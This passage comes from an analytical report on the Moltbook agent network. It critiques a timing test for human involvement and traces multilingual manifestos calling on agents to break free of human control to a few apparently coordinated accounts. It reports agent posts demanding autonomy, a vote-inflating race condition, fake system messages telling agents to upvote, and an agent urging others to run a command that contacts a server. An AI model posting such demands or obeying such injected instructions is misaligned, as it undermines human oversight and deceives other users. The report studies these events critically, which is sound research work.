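No theme started with a regular account. This is very weak support for the timing test, though Li presents it as independent support. Only four of the six first accounts could be classified. Among four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838, the chance of finding no regular one would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance of finding at least three irregular ones would be about 39%. The tracing result is therefore close to what we would expect if timing had nothing to do with who starts a theme.

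The verdict on hostility to humans has a further problem, because the account's CoV of 0.881 is in the mixed class. In a draft dated 7 February, Li rated the theme's origin "mixed", since a human verdict then required a CoV above 1.0. The version of 12 February also allowed a human verdict if a theme's share of posts fell by more than half after the restart, and hostility to humans qualified on that ground. The abstract still wrongly counts it among four themes traced to accounts with irregular timing.

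The theme also differs from demanding autonomy. Li's search terms for it were "anti-human", "humans are", "obsolete", "replace humanity" and "superior to humans". "Total Purge" matches because it opens with "Humans are a failure", but a post complaining about an obsolete software library would match too. None of the three English Awakening posts contains any of these terms. Two of them would count towards consciousness because they include the word "existence", and "Awakening to Autonomy" matches none of the six themes. The fall from 0.43% to 0.06% therefore doesn't show how common demands for autonomy were before or after the restart.

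Finding the first account to use a theme also helps little in judging later accounts that use it. "Total Purge" went up almost 23 hours after the first post that Li's search found. Unless evil wrote both posts, the earlier account's CoV has no bearing on "Total Purge". Agents can also arrive at this theme independently, through their training.

### How an unprompted agent can look irregular

A heartbeat wakes an agent at even intervals, but the agent decides each time whether to post. Suppose it posts on a fraction p of its heartbeats, and each decision is independent of the last. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by the mean gives:

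CoV = √(1 − p)

The expected CoV does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. An unprompted agent that posts on a fifth of its heartbeats has an expected CoV of about 0.89, and it would have to post on more than three quarters of them to get below 0.5. The first account hostile to humans had a CoV of 0.881, which is what the formula gives for an unprompted agent that posts on 22% of its heartbeats, or about once every 18 hours. Many prompted agents would have a similar CoV.

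Some everyday events can raise the expected CoV above 1, although skipping heartbeats does not. *Autoreflection* lists several: replies triggered by another agent's mention, request limits set by the model's provider, laptop shutdowns, and the operator running out of credit. The table shows how some of these affect invented accounts. For the first four accounts, no human asks for any post or theme.

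| Invented account | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on one heartbeat in five | 0.89 | Mixed |
| Posts every two hours from 9:00 to 17:00, then the laptop is off until morning | 1.17 | Irregular |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Irregular |
| Posts every four hours, with one break of 44 hours among 20 normal gaps | 1.44 | Irregular |
| A script publishes a human's manifesto every four hours | 0 | Very regular |

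The third and fourth accounts reflect events during Li's 14 days. *Form Without Function*, which compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, dates the change from four-hour to 30-minute visits to 5 February. The 44-hour break matches the length Li gives for the shutdown. An agent that posted at every opportunity could be classed as human-influenced because the site changed its instructions or went offline. Li describes no correction for either event.

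Interruptions also affect agents that researchers run themselves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer woke each Moltbook agent every 20 minutes. When a session hit server or usage limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They report about 400 sessions per agent in a week, compared with the 504 an uninterrupted timer would have produced. The restarts changed when an agent could post but not its instructions about what to write. Agents like these would be good for checking Li's boundaries because the researchers know each one's instructions.

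The number of posts also affects the result. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them, so its CoV cannot exceed 2.0 and it can never be classed as "very irregular". With so few gaps, chance alone can move an agent from one class to another.

### Machines with irregular timing and humans with regular timing

*Form Without Function* comes closest to a replication, but it interprets irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting or commenting in early March, all but one were irregular, with CoVs well above the study's boundary of 0.7. The paper takes this as a sign of automation because the typical gap for these agents was under four minutes and 26% of all gaps were shorter than a second. Programs that work through a batch of posts and then stop produce bursts separated by silence, which results in a high CoV.

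Unlike Li's, that study counted comments and looked only at the busiest accounts. But it shows that a high CoV alone is not enough to tell a human who interferes from a program that works in bursts.

The very short gaps that Li discards are some of the best evidence of automation. The first post on consciousness in Li's study discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li thought it "consistent with careful human composition". Its author was apparently Dominus, an agent that wrote a post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". *Autoreflection* reports that on the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person could have typed that comment so quickly, so a program was sending at least some of the account's text.

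The evidence against human authorship is stronger for eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for private messages. It posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between them were under a second. Two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, were posted less than a millisecond apart. A person could have written comments in advance and used a script to post them, but could not plausibly have written thousands in that time.

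Regular timing can mislead in the other direction, as the script in the table does. Li concedes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts. An operator could also get regular manifestos from an agent running on an ordinary heartbeat, by writing a persona file that tells it to spread the message of revolution. *When Agents Talk* says operators set posting rules and patterns of engagement in these files, among other things, so the operator may have chosen both the theme and the timing.

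*Autoreflection* concludes that regular posting times can settle whether posting is automated, while irregular ones are only one piece of evidence. That is right about automation, but neither pattern is enough to show who chose a manifesto's theme.

### The shutdown

Li supports the timing test mainly with a natural experiment. After the key reset, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected people who had been actively prompting their agents to do this sooner than people who had left theirs alone. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

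Li's methods section starts the shutdown on 31 January, which would make it almost 68 hours long instead of 44, so the date is probably wrong by a day. Even with the date corrected, the site was still active during the shutdown. The Docs.rs snapshot contains posts from 2 February, *Form Without Function* found a spike in activity that day, and Li's figures include 101 comments from four high-volume accounts.

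This also matters for the before-and-after comparison. According to the methods section, the "before" period ends at 17:35 on 31 January and the "after" period begins at 13:25 on 3 February. At least six Awakening posts went up between those times, so they belong to neither period.

The comparison of 87.7% with 36.9% also mixes two versions of the study. The overall share of irregular accounts is 54.8% in the 12 February version, but 36.8% or 36.9% in the draft, depending on the passage. Using 54.8% would cut the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. That comparison would still be unfair, because the 87.7% also comes from the draft, and Li changed the rules for classifying accounts between the two versions.

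A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself can make an account's posting times irregular. Only accounts that posted both before and after it have the resulting gap of about two days in their records. If many of the accounts that returned in the first six hours after the shutdown had also posted before it, they would tend to have a high CoV even if no human had ever prompted them.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first after the reset. In the abstract, Li writes that human-influenced agents did. But in a passage on changes over time, Li reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% (30 January to 2 February) to 47.9% (3 to 6 February), and explains that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. The figures could both be correct if irregular accounts dominated the first six hours and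 regular ones the next few days, but the explanations conflict, because the reset either required operators to reconnect heartbeat-driven agents or did not. Li treats each result as support for the timing test, so the test would have passed whichever group returned first.

The fall in hostile posts is just as hard to interpret. Li takes it as evidence that these posts depended on people who had lost their connection to their agents. But if prompted agents returned first, their manifestos should have returned too. The theme could equally have disappeared along with unprompted agents, since 474 of the 629 accounts that Li classed as regular early on posted nothing in the days that the revision added.

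The draft offers another reason for doubt. It covered the period up to 5 February and put the share of hostile posts after the restart at 0.14%. Adding five more days of data lowered it to 0.06%. Operators had more time to reconnect during those days, so a lost connection should have mattered less and less. Fading novelty and a growing number of posts on other subjects are better explanations. All six themes fell, and Li attributes the nearly fourfold fall of "my human" to an interruption in the platform's suggestions rather than to a loss of human prompting.

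### What changed between the two versions

Li revised the study within five days. In an author's note, Li acknowledges "extreme time pressure" and heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed for a result | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
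| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (CoV above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the shift towards irregularity to the exclusion of comments and the longer period. The higher minimum probably also contributed, because two gaps are more likely than four to be similar by chance. A result that changes this much with the settings is a poor basis for estimating what share of agents had human help. The three-day comparison has the same weakness, since the regular share was 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February, but 15.3% for the full 14 days.

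The most important change is to the evidence that timing reflects human influence at all. In the draft's abstract, as submitted, Li describes timing as agreeing with independent signs from content, ownership and networks. In the draft, 28.5% of very irregular accounts had owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of very regular accounts. Posts from irregular accounts also scored higher on signs of human involvement, such as promotion and references to completed tasks. Li argued there that if timing were only random variation, it would have "no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

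The revised version found no such relationship. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and neither result was statistically significant. Li then described timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human involvement. They could be separate, since an operator can schedule advertisements or ask for philosophy at odd hours. But Li had written in the draft that finding no relationship would indicate that the measure captured only noise.

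A cruder measure of content may partly explain this result. Li says that language-model scoring was unavailable for the larger collection and that the comparison used simple pattern matching, although the methods section still describes a language model scoring every post. The cruder measure cannot explain why the association also disappeared for ownership, because Li describes the classes of owner in the same words in both versions.

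Li also cites a grouping of posts by meaning as independent support. In the revised paper, Li describes it as covering all 226,938 posts, but reports the same 158 groups, with the same sizes, as in the draft, which covered 91,792. One group is 118 copies of the "Karma for Karma" slogan, all from very irregular accounts. Li is probably right that a human was behind them. 10a Labs counted thousands of copies posted within one minute, which is much better evidence of that than the CoV.

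### Applying the test to one manifesto

The CoV describes a whole account, but readers usually want to know about one post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, leaving 40 equal gaps, and its operator then orders a manifesto halfway between two of the posts. The manifesto splits one gap into two of two hours each, which raises the CoV from 0 to 0.11. The account would still be classed as "very regular", and anyone relying on that label would conclude that the agent wrote the manifesto unprompted.

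Comparing the time of the post with the account's own schedule is more useful. If an agent has posted within a few minutes of 00:00, 04:00, 08:00 and so on for a week, and its manifesto appears at 14:37, something other than the usual heartbeat probably triggered it, perhaps an order from the operator or a mention by another agent. If the manifesto appears at 12:00, the heartbeat is the more likely trigger, but the demand may still have been in the agent's files. The comparison is impossible for an account with no clear schedule.

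Anyone who calculates a CoV should treat the periods before and after the shutdown separately, and split the record again at 5 February. Comments and very short gaps are worth examining too, but separately from the CoV. What the results support is limited:

- A low CoV over dozens of posts, day and night, is good evidence that a timer triggered them.
- Many long texts published within a second of each other point to a program, whatever the CoV.
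- A CoV between 0.5 and 1.0 is compatible with an unprompted agent that often decides not to post.
- A CoV above 1.0 is a reason to look for an operator's involvement, for example on X, but does not establish it.
- An account with fewer than five posts has no usable result.

Li's broader conclusion may still be right about many of the viral posts, but finding out who owns an account, as Harlan Stewart did, is a more direct check than measuring the timing of its posts.

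## Tracing the "Awakening" posts to their accounts

The eight Awakening posts call on agents to free themselves from human control. They appeared in five languages under five account names, and four of the posts are among the ten most upvoted in the Docs.rs snapshot. Four of the five accounts were also the busiest commenters on Moltbook, and one operator may have run them all, so the posts may not reflect a movement.

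### The posts and their authors

The table lists the posts in the order they appeared, with foreign titles translated into English. The vote and comment counts date from the early hours of 4 February. The upvotes don't measure how many agents approved, because one account could upvote the same post dozens of times.

| Posted (UTC) | Title | Language | Account | Upvotes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
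| 2 Feb, 11:44:18 | "AI's Breakthrough" | Chinese | Jorday | 534,032 | 2,161 |
| 2 Feb, 15:43:12 | "Awakening Code" | English | WinWard | 115,822 | 1,105 |
| 2 Feb, 19:57:51 | "Awakening to Autonomy" | English | SlimeZone | 682,775 | 1,462 |
| 2 Feb, 23:04:36 | "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" | English | EnronEnjoyer | 719,007 | 3,374 |
| 2 Feb, 23:06:48 | "Awakening to the Silent Book" | Spanish | MilkMan | 238,791 | 570 |
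| 3 Feb, 02:07:04 | "The Road to Autonomy" | Chinese | MilkMan | 535,918 | 467 |
| 3 Feb, 17:42:59 | "Freedom or Script?" | Dutch | MilkMan | 87,719 | 106 |
| 3 Feb, 19:43:01 | "Hostages of Freedom" | Russian | WinWard | 132,053 | 88 |

The same five accounts wrote only one of the other 92 posts in the snapshot, a joke by EnronEnjoyer.

Five of the eight posts went up on 2 February, which Li includes in the shutdown. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) counted 7,899 posts from that day.

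### The comment flood of 5 February

Li came across four of these accounts while studying comments. EnronEnjoyer had posted 46,074 comments, WinWard 40,219, MilkMan 30,970 and SlimeZone 14,136. Together, these 131,399 comments made up 32.4% of those Li had collected for the site's first days.

The four accounts posted 118,199 of their 118,455 comments with a usable timestamp (99.8%) on 5 February, an average of more than one a second. They had made 120 comments on 31 January, 101 on 2 February and 35 on 3 February. On 5 February they mostly replied to new posts that few others had noticed. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they replied to had fewer than ten upvotes, and their replies came about 12 minutes after the post on average, compared with 2.4 hours for ordinary accounts.

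*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a different collection and found that the same four accounts, WinWard, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, were the most active of 27,269 agents. Together they wrote 28% of the comments. EnronEnjoyer has 26,018 comments in this collection, far fewer than in Li's data, and SlimeZone has 19,975, more than in Li's. Each collection must therefore have missed thousands of comments.

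Li does not discuss the eight Awakening posts. Zhang and colleagues list three of them among the four highest-scoring posts they classify as attacks or safety-related, but don't mention that the agents that wrote those three are also among their four most active agents. The link between the posts and the comment flood is therefore this report's inference and appears in neither study.

### Whether one operator ran the four accounts

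Li concludes that a single person controlled the four accounts, mainly because their comments came so close together. Li found 877 posts where at least two of the four had commented. The median gap between one account's comment and another's was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Li suggests that a script worked through the posts and commented from each account in turn.

The gaps are short, but they do not show the "mechanical precision" that Li describes. Li's own method section sets out what to expect. Independent accounts should produce gaps that follow an exponential distribution, the usual pattern for waits between random events, and a script should produce gaps clustered tightly around one interval. The paper gives no result for this comparison, but its figures allow a rough check:

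| | Exponential with a 12-second median | Li's data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of gaps | Under 5 seconds | Under 4 seconds |
| Longest quarter of gaps | Over 24 seconds | Over 47 seconds |
| Gaps over a minute | 3% | 24% |

The data fit neither pattern well. A script could still produce such gaps if the model took longer to write some comments than others. Two unrelated programs would also leave comments close together if both answered new posts as soon as they appeared. The average delay of 12 minutes makes this less likely, because programs that started separately and ran that far behind would often comment minutes apart.

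### Posting times that line up

The posting times of the manifestos themselves are another clue. Three of the eight posts went up about 43 minutes past the hour, within the same 14-second window: WinWard's English post at 15:43:12 on 2 February, MilkMan's Dutch post at 17:42:59 on 3 February, and WinWard's Russian post two hours and two seconds after that. If the eight posts had gone up at random moments, the chance of any three lining up so closely would be about 1 in 400.

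A program posting for both accounts on a fixed schedule would easily explain this. Agents belonging to different people would normally start running at unrelated minutes.

The odds of 1 in 400 somewhat overstate the case, because the pattern came to light only after a search through the posting times. "Total Purge", which the account evil posted on 30 January, also appeared within a few seconds of 43 minutes past the hour, by coincidence, as nothing else connects it to these accounts. MilkMan's other two posts don't fit the schedule. Both went up about seven minutes past the hour, three hours and 16 seconds apart, so any shared timer must have changed or restarted in between.

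EnronEnjoyer's manifesto and MilkMan's Spanish one appeared 132 seconds apart. This is weaker evidence, since eight posts made at random times over 32 hours would include a pair that close about one time in 20.

### Faults in the text

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than the posts' common theme and stock phrases, which cannot establish one. Fluent models rarely make such mistakes, and operators usually have no reason to copy them.

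WinWard's Russian post has the most errors. The phrase *vremya prishlo* ("the time has come") appears twice as *vremyashlo*, missing the space and the syllable *pri* both times. English words run directly into Russian ones, as in "myThink", where *my* means "we". MilkMan's Dutch post contains words that do not exist in Dutch.

Jorday's Chinese post switches to English for "anything" and "possibilities", as MilkMan's does for "shackles". Jorday's post also has a closing quotation mark followed by an opening one between paragraphs, though no quotation begins before them. This could happen if a program joined several quoted pieces of model output and nobody edited the result.

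Faults like these suggest a small model, or a larger one with settings that made it choose unlikely words too often. They appear in posts from three accounts. SlimeZone's post has the leftover list of translated titles, including ones in Spanish and Chinese. MilkMan had posted manifestos in both languages within about six hours. If SlimeZone's prompt asked for versions in other languages, MilkMan's posts look like they came from the same project.

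The simplest explanation is that one program sent prompts to a model and published the answers through several accounts. Its operator would have asked for posts in various languages about freedom from humans, and probably didn't read them closely before they went up.

### Evidence against a single pipeline

**The comments were varied.** Li converted the comments into lists of numbers representing their meaning and scored their similarity, where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated. Comments by the same account averaged 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for a random sample of other commenters. Li acknowledges that this counts against a single operator, and suggests either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

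The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because ordinary commenters on Moltbook were very repetitive. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of templates, so a program that simply answered whatever post it was shown would look varied by comparison. Li also found that comments by different accounts among the four scored 0.160, almost the same as comments by a single account. The accounts therefore had no distinct subjects or styles, as expected if the same program wrote for all of them. But Li gives no such figure for pairs of unrelated accounts, which might score much the same.

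**Freedom was a small part of what the accounts posted.** Zhang and colleagues counted 230 posts by the four accounts up to 5 February, or 302 including Jorday's. The eight manifestos make up less than 3% of the 302. Two and a half hours after its manifesto, EnronEnjoyer posted a joke called "The Magic Conch!", which reads in full: "The Conch is one the Conch is life! Praise the Conch!" It received 923,258 upvotes, more than any of the manifestos. If there was a pipeline, freedom from humans was probably one of several subjects, or the model may have chosen it after a vaguer request for something provocative. Anyone could check how often the theme recurs in the Moltbook Observatory Archive, which Zhang and colleagues used.

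The flood began on 5 February, two days after the last Awakening post. It mostly targeted new posts with few votes, while the manifestos were older and had more votes. EnronEnjoyer's manifesto had 3,374 comments in the early hours of 4 February and 3,457 in the data of Zhang and colleagues, which run to 5 February. Over the same period, SlimeZone's gained 71 and MilkMan's Chinese post gained 96. Unless those later counts were saved before the flood, hardly any of the flood's comments went to these three posts. The operator may have had different purposes on 2 and 5 February, or the accounts may have had different users on those days.

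**An outsider could have used the accounts.** All eight posts date from the takeover period. Someone with several stolen keys could have posted the manifestos and then lost access at the key reset, leaving the real owners to produce the flood. The data contain no evidence of theft, and the four accounts had already made some comments on 31 January. But the possibility weakens any argument based on account names alone.

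**Agents may have copied one another.** The posts had enough votes to reach the top of the site, where other agents would read them. Copying could explain the shared theme and phrases, but not why the imitators were the same accounts that dominated the comments three days later, or why two of them posted at the same point in the hour.

### Jorday and the missing operator

Jorday posted the first of the eight manifestos but is not one of Li's four accounts, perhaps only because Li examined just the top four commenters. Zhang and colleagues rank Jorday as the seventh most active agent, with 72 posts and 12,954 comments. That is 180 comments per post, compared with 354 to 554 for Li's four accounts. ClaudeOpenBot, an account with no known link to the manifestos, has a ratio close to Jorday's.

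Li did not test whether Jorday's comments coincided with the others'. Jorday's connection to the group rests on the subject of its post, the mixture of Chinese and English, and the posting time. Jorday posted at 11:44:18, which is 66 seconds later in the hour than WinWard's English post. A random time would fall as close to the three matching posts about once in 25 tries. Jorday could equally have been a separate account whose post inspired the rest.

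Zhang and colleagues also searched for groups of agents with a common owner. They looked for duplicate text, numbered names, agents that replied to themselves, and pairs active in the same ten-minute periods. They flagged 3,734 agents, but none of these five accounts is in the clusters they name. This is only slight evidence that the accounts were independent, because the paper names just a few clusters as examples, and accounts with unrelated names and varied comments would pass most of the tests.

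No published source appears to have identified the operator. Price and colleagues, who rank EnronEnjoyer and WinWard among the 20 widest-ranging commenters in their collection, warn that who or what runs an account "cannot be established from public traces alone". The next check would be the owners' names on X, which some public datasets include. If two of the five accounts had the same owner, that would be much better evidence than the timing. Different owners would prove less, because people can open extra X accounts for the purpose. Li found that 31% of the X accounts that owned agents had no followers. Moltbook's own records of where each request came from might settle the question, if Meta has kept them.

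### How far the inference goes

Software almost certainly posted the comments for EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, because no person could have typed so many in a day. One operator or a small team probably ran all four accounts, though this is unproven. The short gaps between comments, the matching post times and the similar faults in the text all suggest this, but each would be weak evidence by itself.

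It is more likely than not that this same operator published the seven manifestos under those names, but this claim is a little weaker because two days passed in between and the keys could have been stolen. It is unclear whether Jorday belongs to the group.

The operator's request is the least certain part. An instruction to write about freedom from humans best fits the posts, but no outsider has seen the prompt. If the operator asked only for something dramatic, the model chose the theme, and the posts would be slightly stronger evidence of what such a model tends to write.

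Five accounts, perhaps with one person behind them, wrote the posts demanding freedom that were at the top of Moltbook on 3 February. Because the posts were in several languages, a reader could easily have believed that they came from agents all over the world. Checking what else the accounts behind such manifestos posted that week can help show whether the manifestos are independent.

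## Measuring how other agents responded

One operator may have published most of the Awakening posts, but other agents could still have adopted their demands. Outsiders can look at a manifesto's votes, the number and depth of its comments, other agents' replies, and whether any agent behaved differently afterwards. Changed behaviour is the strongest evidence, and votes are the weakest because one Moltbook account could cast dozens at once.

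### Votes

At 22:53 UTC on 2 February, an agent called CircuitDreamer posted "The Scoreboard is Fake", which disclosed a flaw in how Moltbook counted votes. "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" went up eleven minutes later. Both posts are in the Docs.rs snapshot.

Moltbook checked whether an account had already voted on a post before recording its upvote, but it did not lock the record between those two steps. This created a race condition. If one account sent 50 upvotes at once, many of them passed the check before the site had recorded the first, and each of those counted. According to CircuitDreamer, one run added 30 to 40 votes.

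The flaw was probably not new. On 31 January another agent, Claude_OpusPartyPooper, had complained that the site did not filter out repeat votes and claimed that bots had produced Shellraiser's 316,000 votes. Alexander also concluded that Shellraiser's operator had cheated, because Moltbook did not have that many AIs.

"Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" had 719,007 upvotes in a snapshot taken roughly 27 hours after it was posted. At 35 votes a run, a script would have needed about 20,500 runs, or one every five seconds, which is easy. CircuitDreamer doesn't say whether an account could do this more than once on the same post. If not, someone would have needed about 20,500 accounts, which were easy to get through bulk registration.

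It is much harder to believe that the votes were honest. The total comes to 42 votes for each of the site's roughly 17,000 owners, and it is nearly 13 times the number of agents (55,932) that posted anything in the two weeks Li studied. It cannot be a count of agents that agreed with the post, though this doesn't prove that anyone used CircuitDreamer's method on it.

The upvote totals also changed in ways that opinion would not explain. The same account posted "Total Purge" and "The Silicon Zoo" 78 minutes apart, on much the same theme. When an agent named Clawd_RD recorded the top posts shortly after 13:00 on 31 January, "Total Purge" had 54,884 upvotes and "The Silicon Zoo" had 35,779. By 4 February, "Total Purge" had more than doubled to 112,194, while "The Silicon Zoo" had gained 216.

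Downvotes are also an unreliable measure of disapproval. A bland thank-you message from MoltReg, a tool for connecting agents to the site, had 297,703 of them. The 5,602 downvotes on "The Silicon Zoo", compared with seven for the EnronEnjoyer manifesto, therefore may not reflect disapproval.

Even a vote cast by an agent may not express a view. *When Agents Talk* describes posts with fake system messages that instruct agents to upvote or follow an account. In one such campaign, the two accounts behind the "Karma for Karma" slogan published 1,884 posts on 31 January. An agent that obeyed would have voted without considering the text.

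Moltbook seems to have removed the inflated votes later. 10a Labs collected posts from the site on 12 and 13 February, and none of the 98 topics in its data averages more than 233 upvotes. A single post with 700,000 upvotes would have raised even the largest topic's average above 2,000. Li's figures also suggest that the votes were removed, since they work out to about 1.9 million upvotes for all 226,938 posts, whereas the top three posts in the Docs.rs snapshot have 2.8 million between them. Li may have saved some posts before they received the inflated votes, but that would not explain the low averages in the 10a Labs data. Vote counts from early February are therefore worth checking against later copies of the same posts.

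### Comment counts

Comments take slightly more effort than votes, and the flaw in the voting system did not affect them. But older posts have had longer to collect comments, so it is best to compare posts from about the same time. The snapshot contains seven posts from the last 70 minutes of 2 February.

| Post | Time (UTC) | Upvotes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Scoreboard is Fake" | 22:53 | 680,442 | 7,041 |
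| "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" | 23:04 | 719,007 | 3,374 |
| "Awakening to the Silent Book" (Spanish) | 23:06 | 238,791 | 570 |
| "NUCLEAR WAR" | 23:09 | 695,907 | 865 |
| A proposed language for agents | 23:31 | 33,743 | 93 |
| "LLM is a desire-machine" | 23:45 | 18,084 | 71 |
| AgentHenry's token to pay its bills | 23:57 | 3,401 | 107 |

CircuitDreamer's complaint about the voting system had twice as many comments as the manifesto. "NUCLEAR WAR" had nearly as many upvotes as the manifesto but only a quarter as many comments.

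Posts received some comments regardless of their content. On 3 February, an account named Tendrilmind posted a test message that read "Checking basic post functionality". It had 51 comments when the snapshot was taken, and many other posts from that day had between 50 and 60. WinWard's Russian manifesto had 88, and MilkMan's Dutch one had 106. If any post from that day would have received about 50 comments, the content of the two manifestos attracted around 40 and 55 more.

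10a Labs reports as one of its main findings that posts on identity and philosophy drew more comments than technical posts, but the results in its table are more mixed. The table includes only posts with more than 50 comments, so it compares activity among busy threads and can't show how likely a post was to reach that level.

| Topic | Posts | Average comments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing connections to the site | 39 | 3,999.6 |
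| Consciousness and subjective experience | 27 | 2,583.7 |
| Workflow automation | 50 | 2,141.3 |
| New member introductions | 85 | 2,140.4 |
| AI church and robotheism | 38 | 1,751.8 |
| Supply-chain security | 113 | 1,540.3 |
| Automated test posts | 12 | 804.0 |
| Long-term memory | 294 | 780.1 |
| Human extinction and AI control | 20 | 773.2 |
| Freedom of choice and autonomy | 13 | 677.4 |
| Ethics and governance of autonomous agents | 51 | 540.3 |

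Posts about consciousness were popular, as 10a Labs reports, but posts about autonomy were not. The 51 posts on the ethics and governance of autonomous agents averaged fewer comments than automated test posts, and about a quarter as many as greetings from new members. Posts on sovereign infrastructure and on asking permission averaged only slightly more, at 760.0 and 737.2 comments. The table therefore does not support the idea that agents found demands for freedom especially interesting.

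These averages are good enough for ranking topics but not for much else. A few very large threads can raise an average, and the report does not give medians. It also gives a total of "over 140,000" comments on all 4,943 posts, but its averages imply about 229,000 for the memory topic alone (294 posts averaging 780.1 comments). The lower figure may cover only the comments the researchers saved.

### Depth and return visits

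Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment. Most commenters probably never answered one another, so even a manifesto with 3,000 comments was unlikely to have started a debate.

Li also measured how often agents commented on each other's posts. If agent A comments on a post by agent B, that creates a link from A to B, and the link counts as returned if B has also commented on a post by A. Among 22,620 agents and 68,207 links, Li found 371 pairs with links in both directions, so 742 links, or 1.09%, were returned. Li puts the usual rate in human social networks at 20% to 30%.

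Li's measure does not count an author's reply to a commenter under its own post as a return visit. Li's collection also has complete threads for only 11.6% of all comments, and any return visit missing from it is treated as if it never happened. If the collection had caught links at random at that rate, the true figure would be nearer 9%, still well below the human range. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* used different data and counted replies to comments as links, and it also reports low reciprocity and little sustained exchange between pairs of agents.

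Agents mostly came across each other by chance. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened under posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and 0.8% began with one agent mentioning the other by name. So a comment under a manifesto may show only that the post was in the feed when the agent became active.

### Whether a theme fades in the replies

Li also reports that content traits fade as a thread goes deeper, with a half-life of 0.58 levels in threads started by accounts with irregular timing and 0.72 in threads started by regular ones. Li calls the first kind "human-seeded", though irregular timing is weak evidence of a human's involvement. The curve that Li fitted is:

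y(d) = a × e^(−λd) + c

Here d is the level of the reply, with the post itself at 0, and λ sets how fast the value declines. The floor, c, is the value that very deep replies approach, and a is how far above it the post starts. After one level, about 30% of that excess is left if the half-life is 0.58 levels, and about 38% if it is 0.72.

Li gives figures alongside the curves for only one trait, the average number of words, even though the results sound like they measure how fast an idea dies out.

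| Thread started by | Post | First level of replies | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular accounts | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
| Regular accounts | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

The word counts don't fit the half-lives either. In the first row, length falls by 54 words and then by 49. If only 30% of the excess remained after each level, the second fall would be about 30% of the first, or 16 words. In the second row, length does not fall at the first level. Both rows also come from only 267 threads, so the half-lives are best ignored.

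Even a good fit would not help much in judging a manifesto, since replies are often shorter than the posts they answer. A seven-word reply such as "I'm in, when do we stop work?" would be far more serious than a page of philosophy.

More relevantly, Li found in the same study that 97.1% of matches for search terms expressing hostility to humans were in top-level posts, compared with an average of 91% across the six themes Li traced. Agents seldom used these terms in replies. They could still have agreed in other words, so the next step is to read the replies.

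### Sorting the replies

No published study appears to have sorted the replies to these manifestos by type. Sorting them would not be difficult, because several of the public collections include comment text, and the 6.7 million comments used in *Form Without Function* run to 9 March. Five categories would cover most of the replies.

| Kind of reply | How to recognise it | Example from Moltbook |
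|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Repeats the demand, adds to it or offers help | Two agents offering to join a strike |
| Mockery | Ridicules the author without answering the argument | A reply to "Total Purge" |
| Rebuttal | Disputes a premise, the demand or the plan | Objections to treating agents as workers |
| Advertising | Asks for money, followers or converts | An agent inviting hundreds of authors to join its religion |
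| Template text | Would fit under any post | Identical comments in many threads |

The mocking reply compared the energy of "Total Purge" to that of an edgy teenager. That describes the prose fairly but doesn't answer any of the manifesto's claims, including that humans used agents as slaves. An agent might dislike the style and still share the grievance. A joke that contains a reason, such as one about who would pay the electricity bill after the purge, should be classified as a rebuttal.

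Advertising and template text are likely to fill much of any thread. Li found strong signs of promotion in 21.8% of posts, 27.8% of first-level replies and 7.2% of second-level replies. About half of all comments in the collection that Zhang and colleagues used were exact copies of a template. Anyone sorting replies should first remove duplicates, then set aside the accounts behind the flood of 5 February, and then take a random sample. A sample of 200 comments would estimate the share in each category to within about 7 percentage points. Doing the same count for an ordinary post from the same hour would show whether agents agreed with the manifesto more than they agree with other posts.

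Research on how agents correct one another has focused on dangerous instructions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites work by Manik, who found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts. In one clear case of attempted correction, Claude_OpusPartyPooper warned other agents about ClawdOpus45, which was asking them to run a command that contacted its operator's server. Claude_OpusPartyPooper told them not to run it, explained what the server recorded, and claimed to have helped push ClawdOpus45's posts down to −100 votes. This warning was far more specific than any known reply from agents to the Awakening posts.

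### Answers in separate posts

Several agents responded to manifestos with their own posts, which the Docs.rs snapshot preserves in full. These agents mostly objected to manifestos in general and rarely discussed whether agents should be free.

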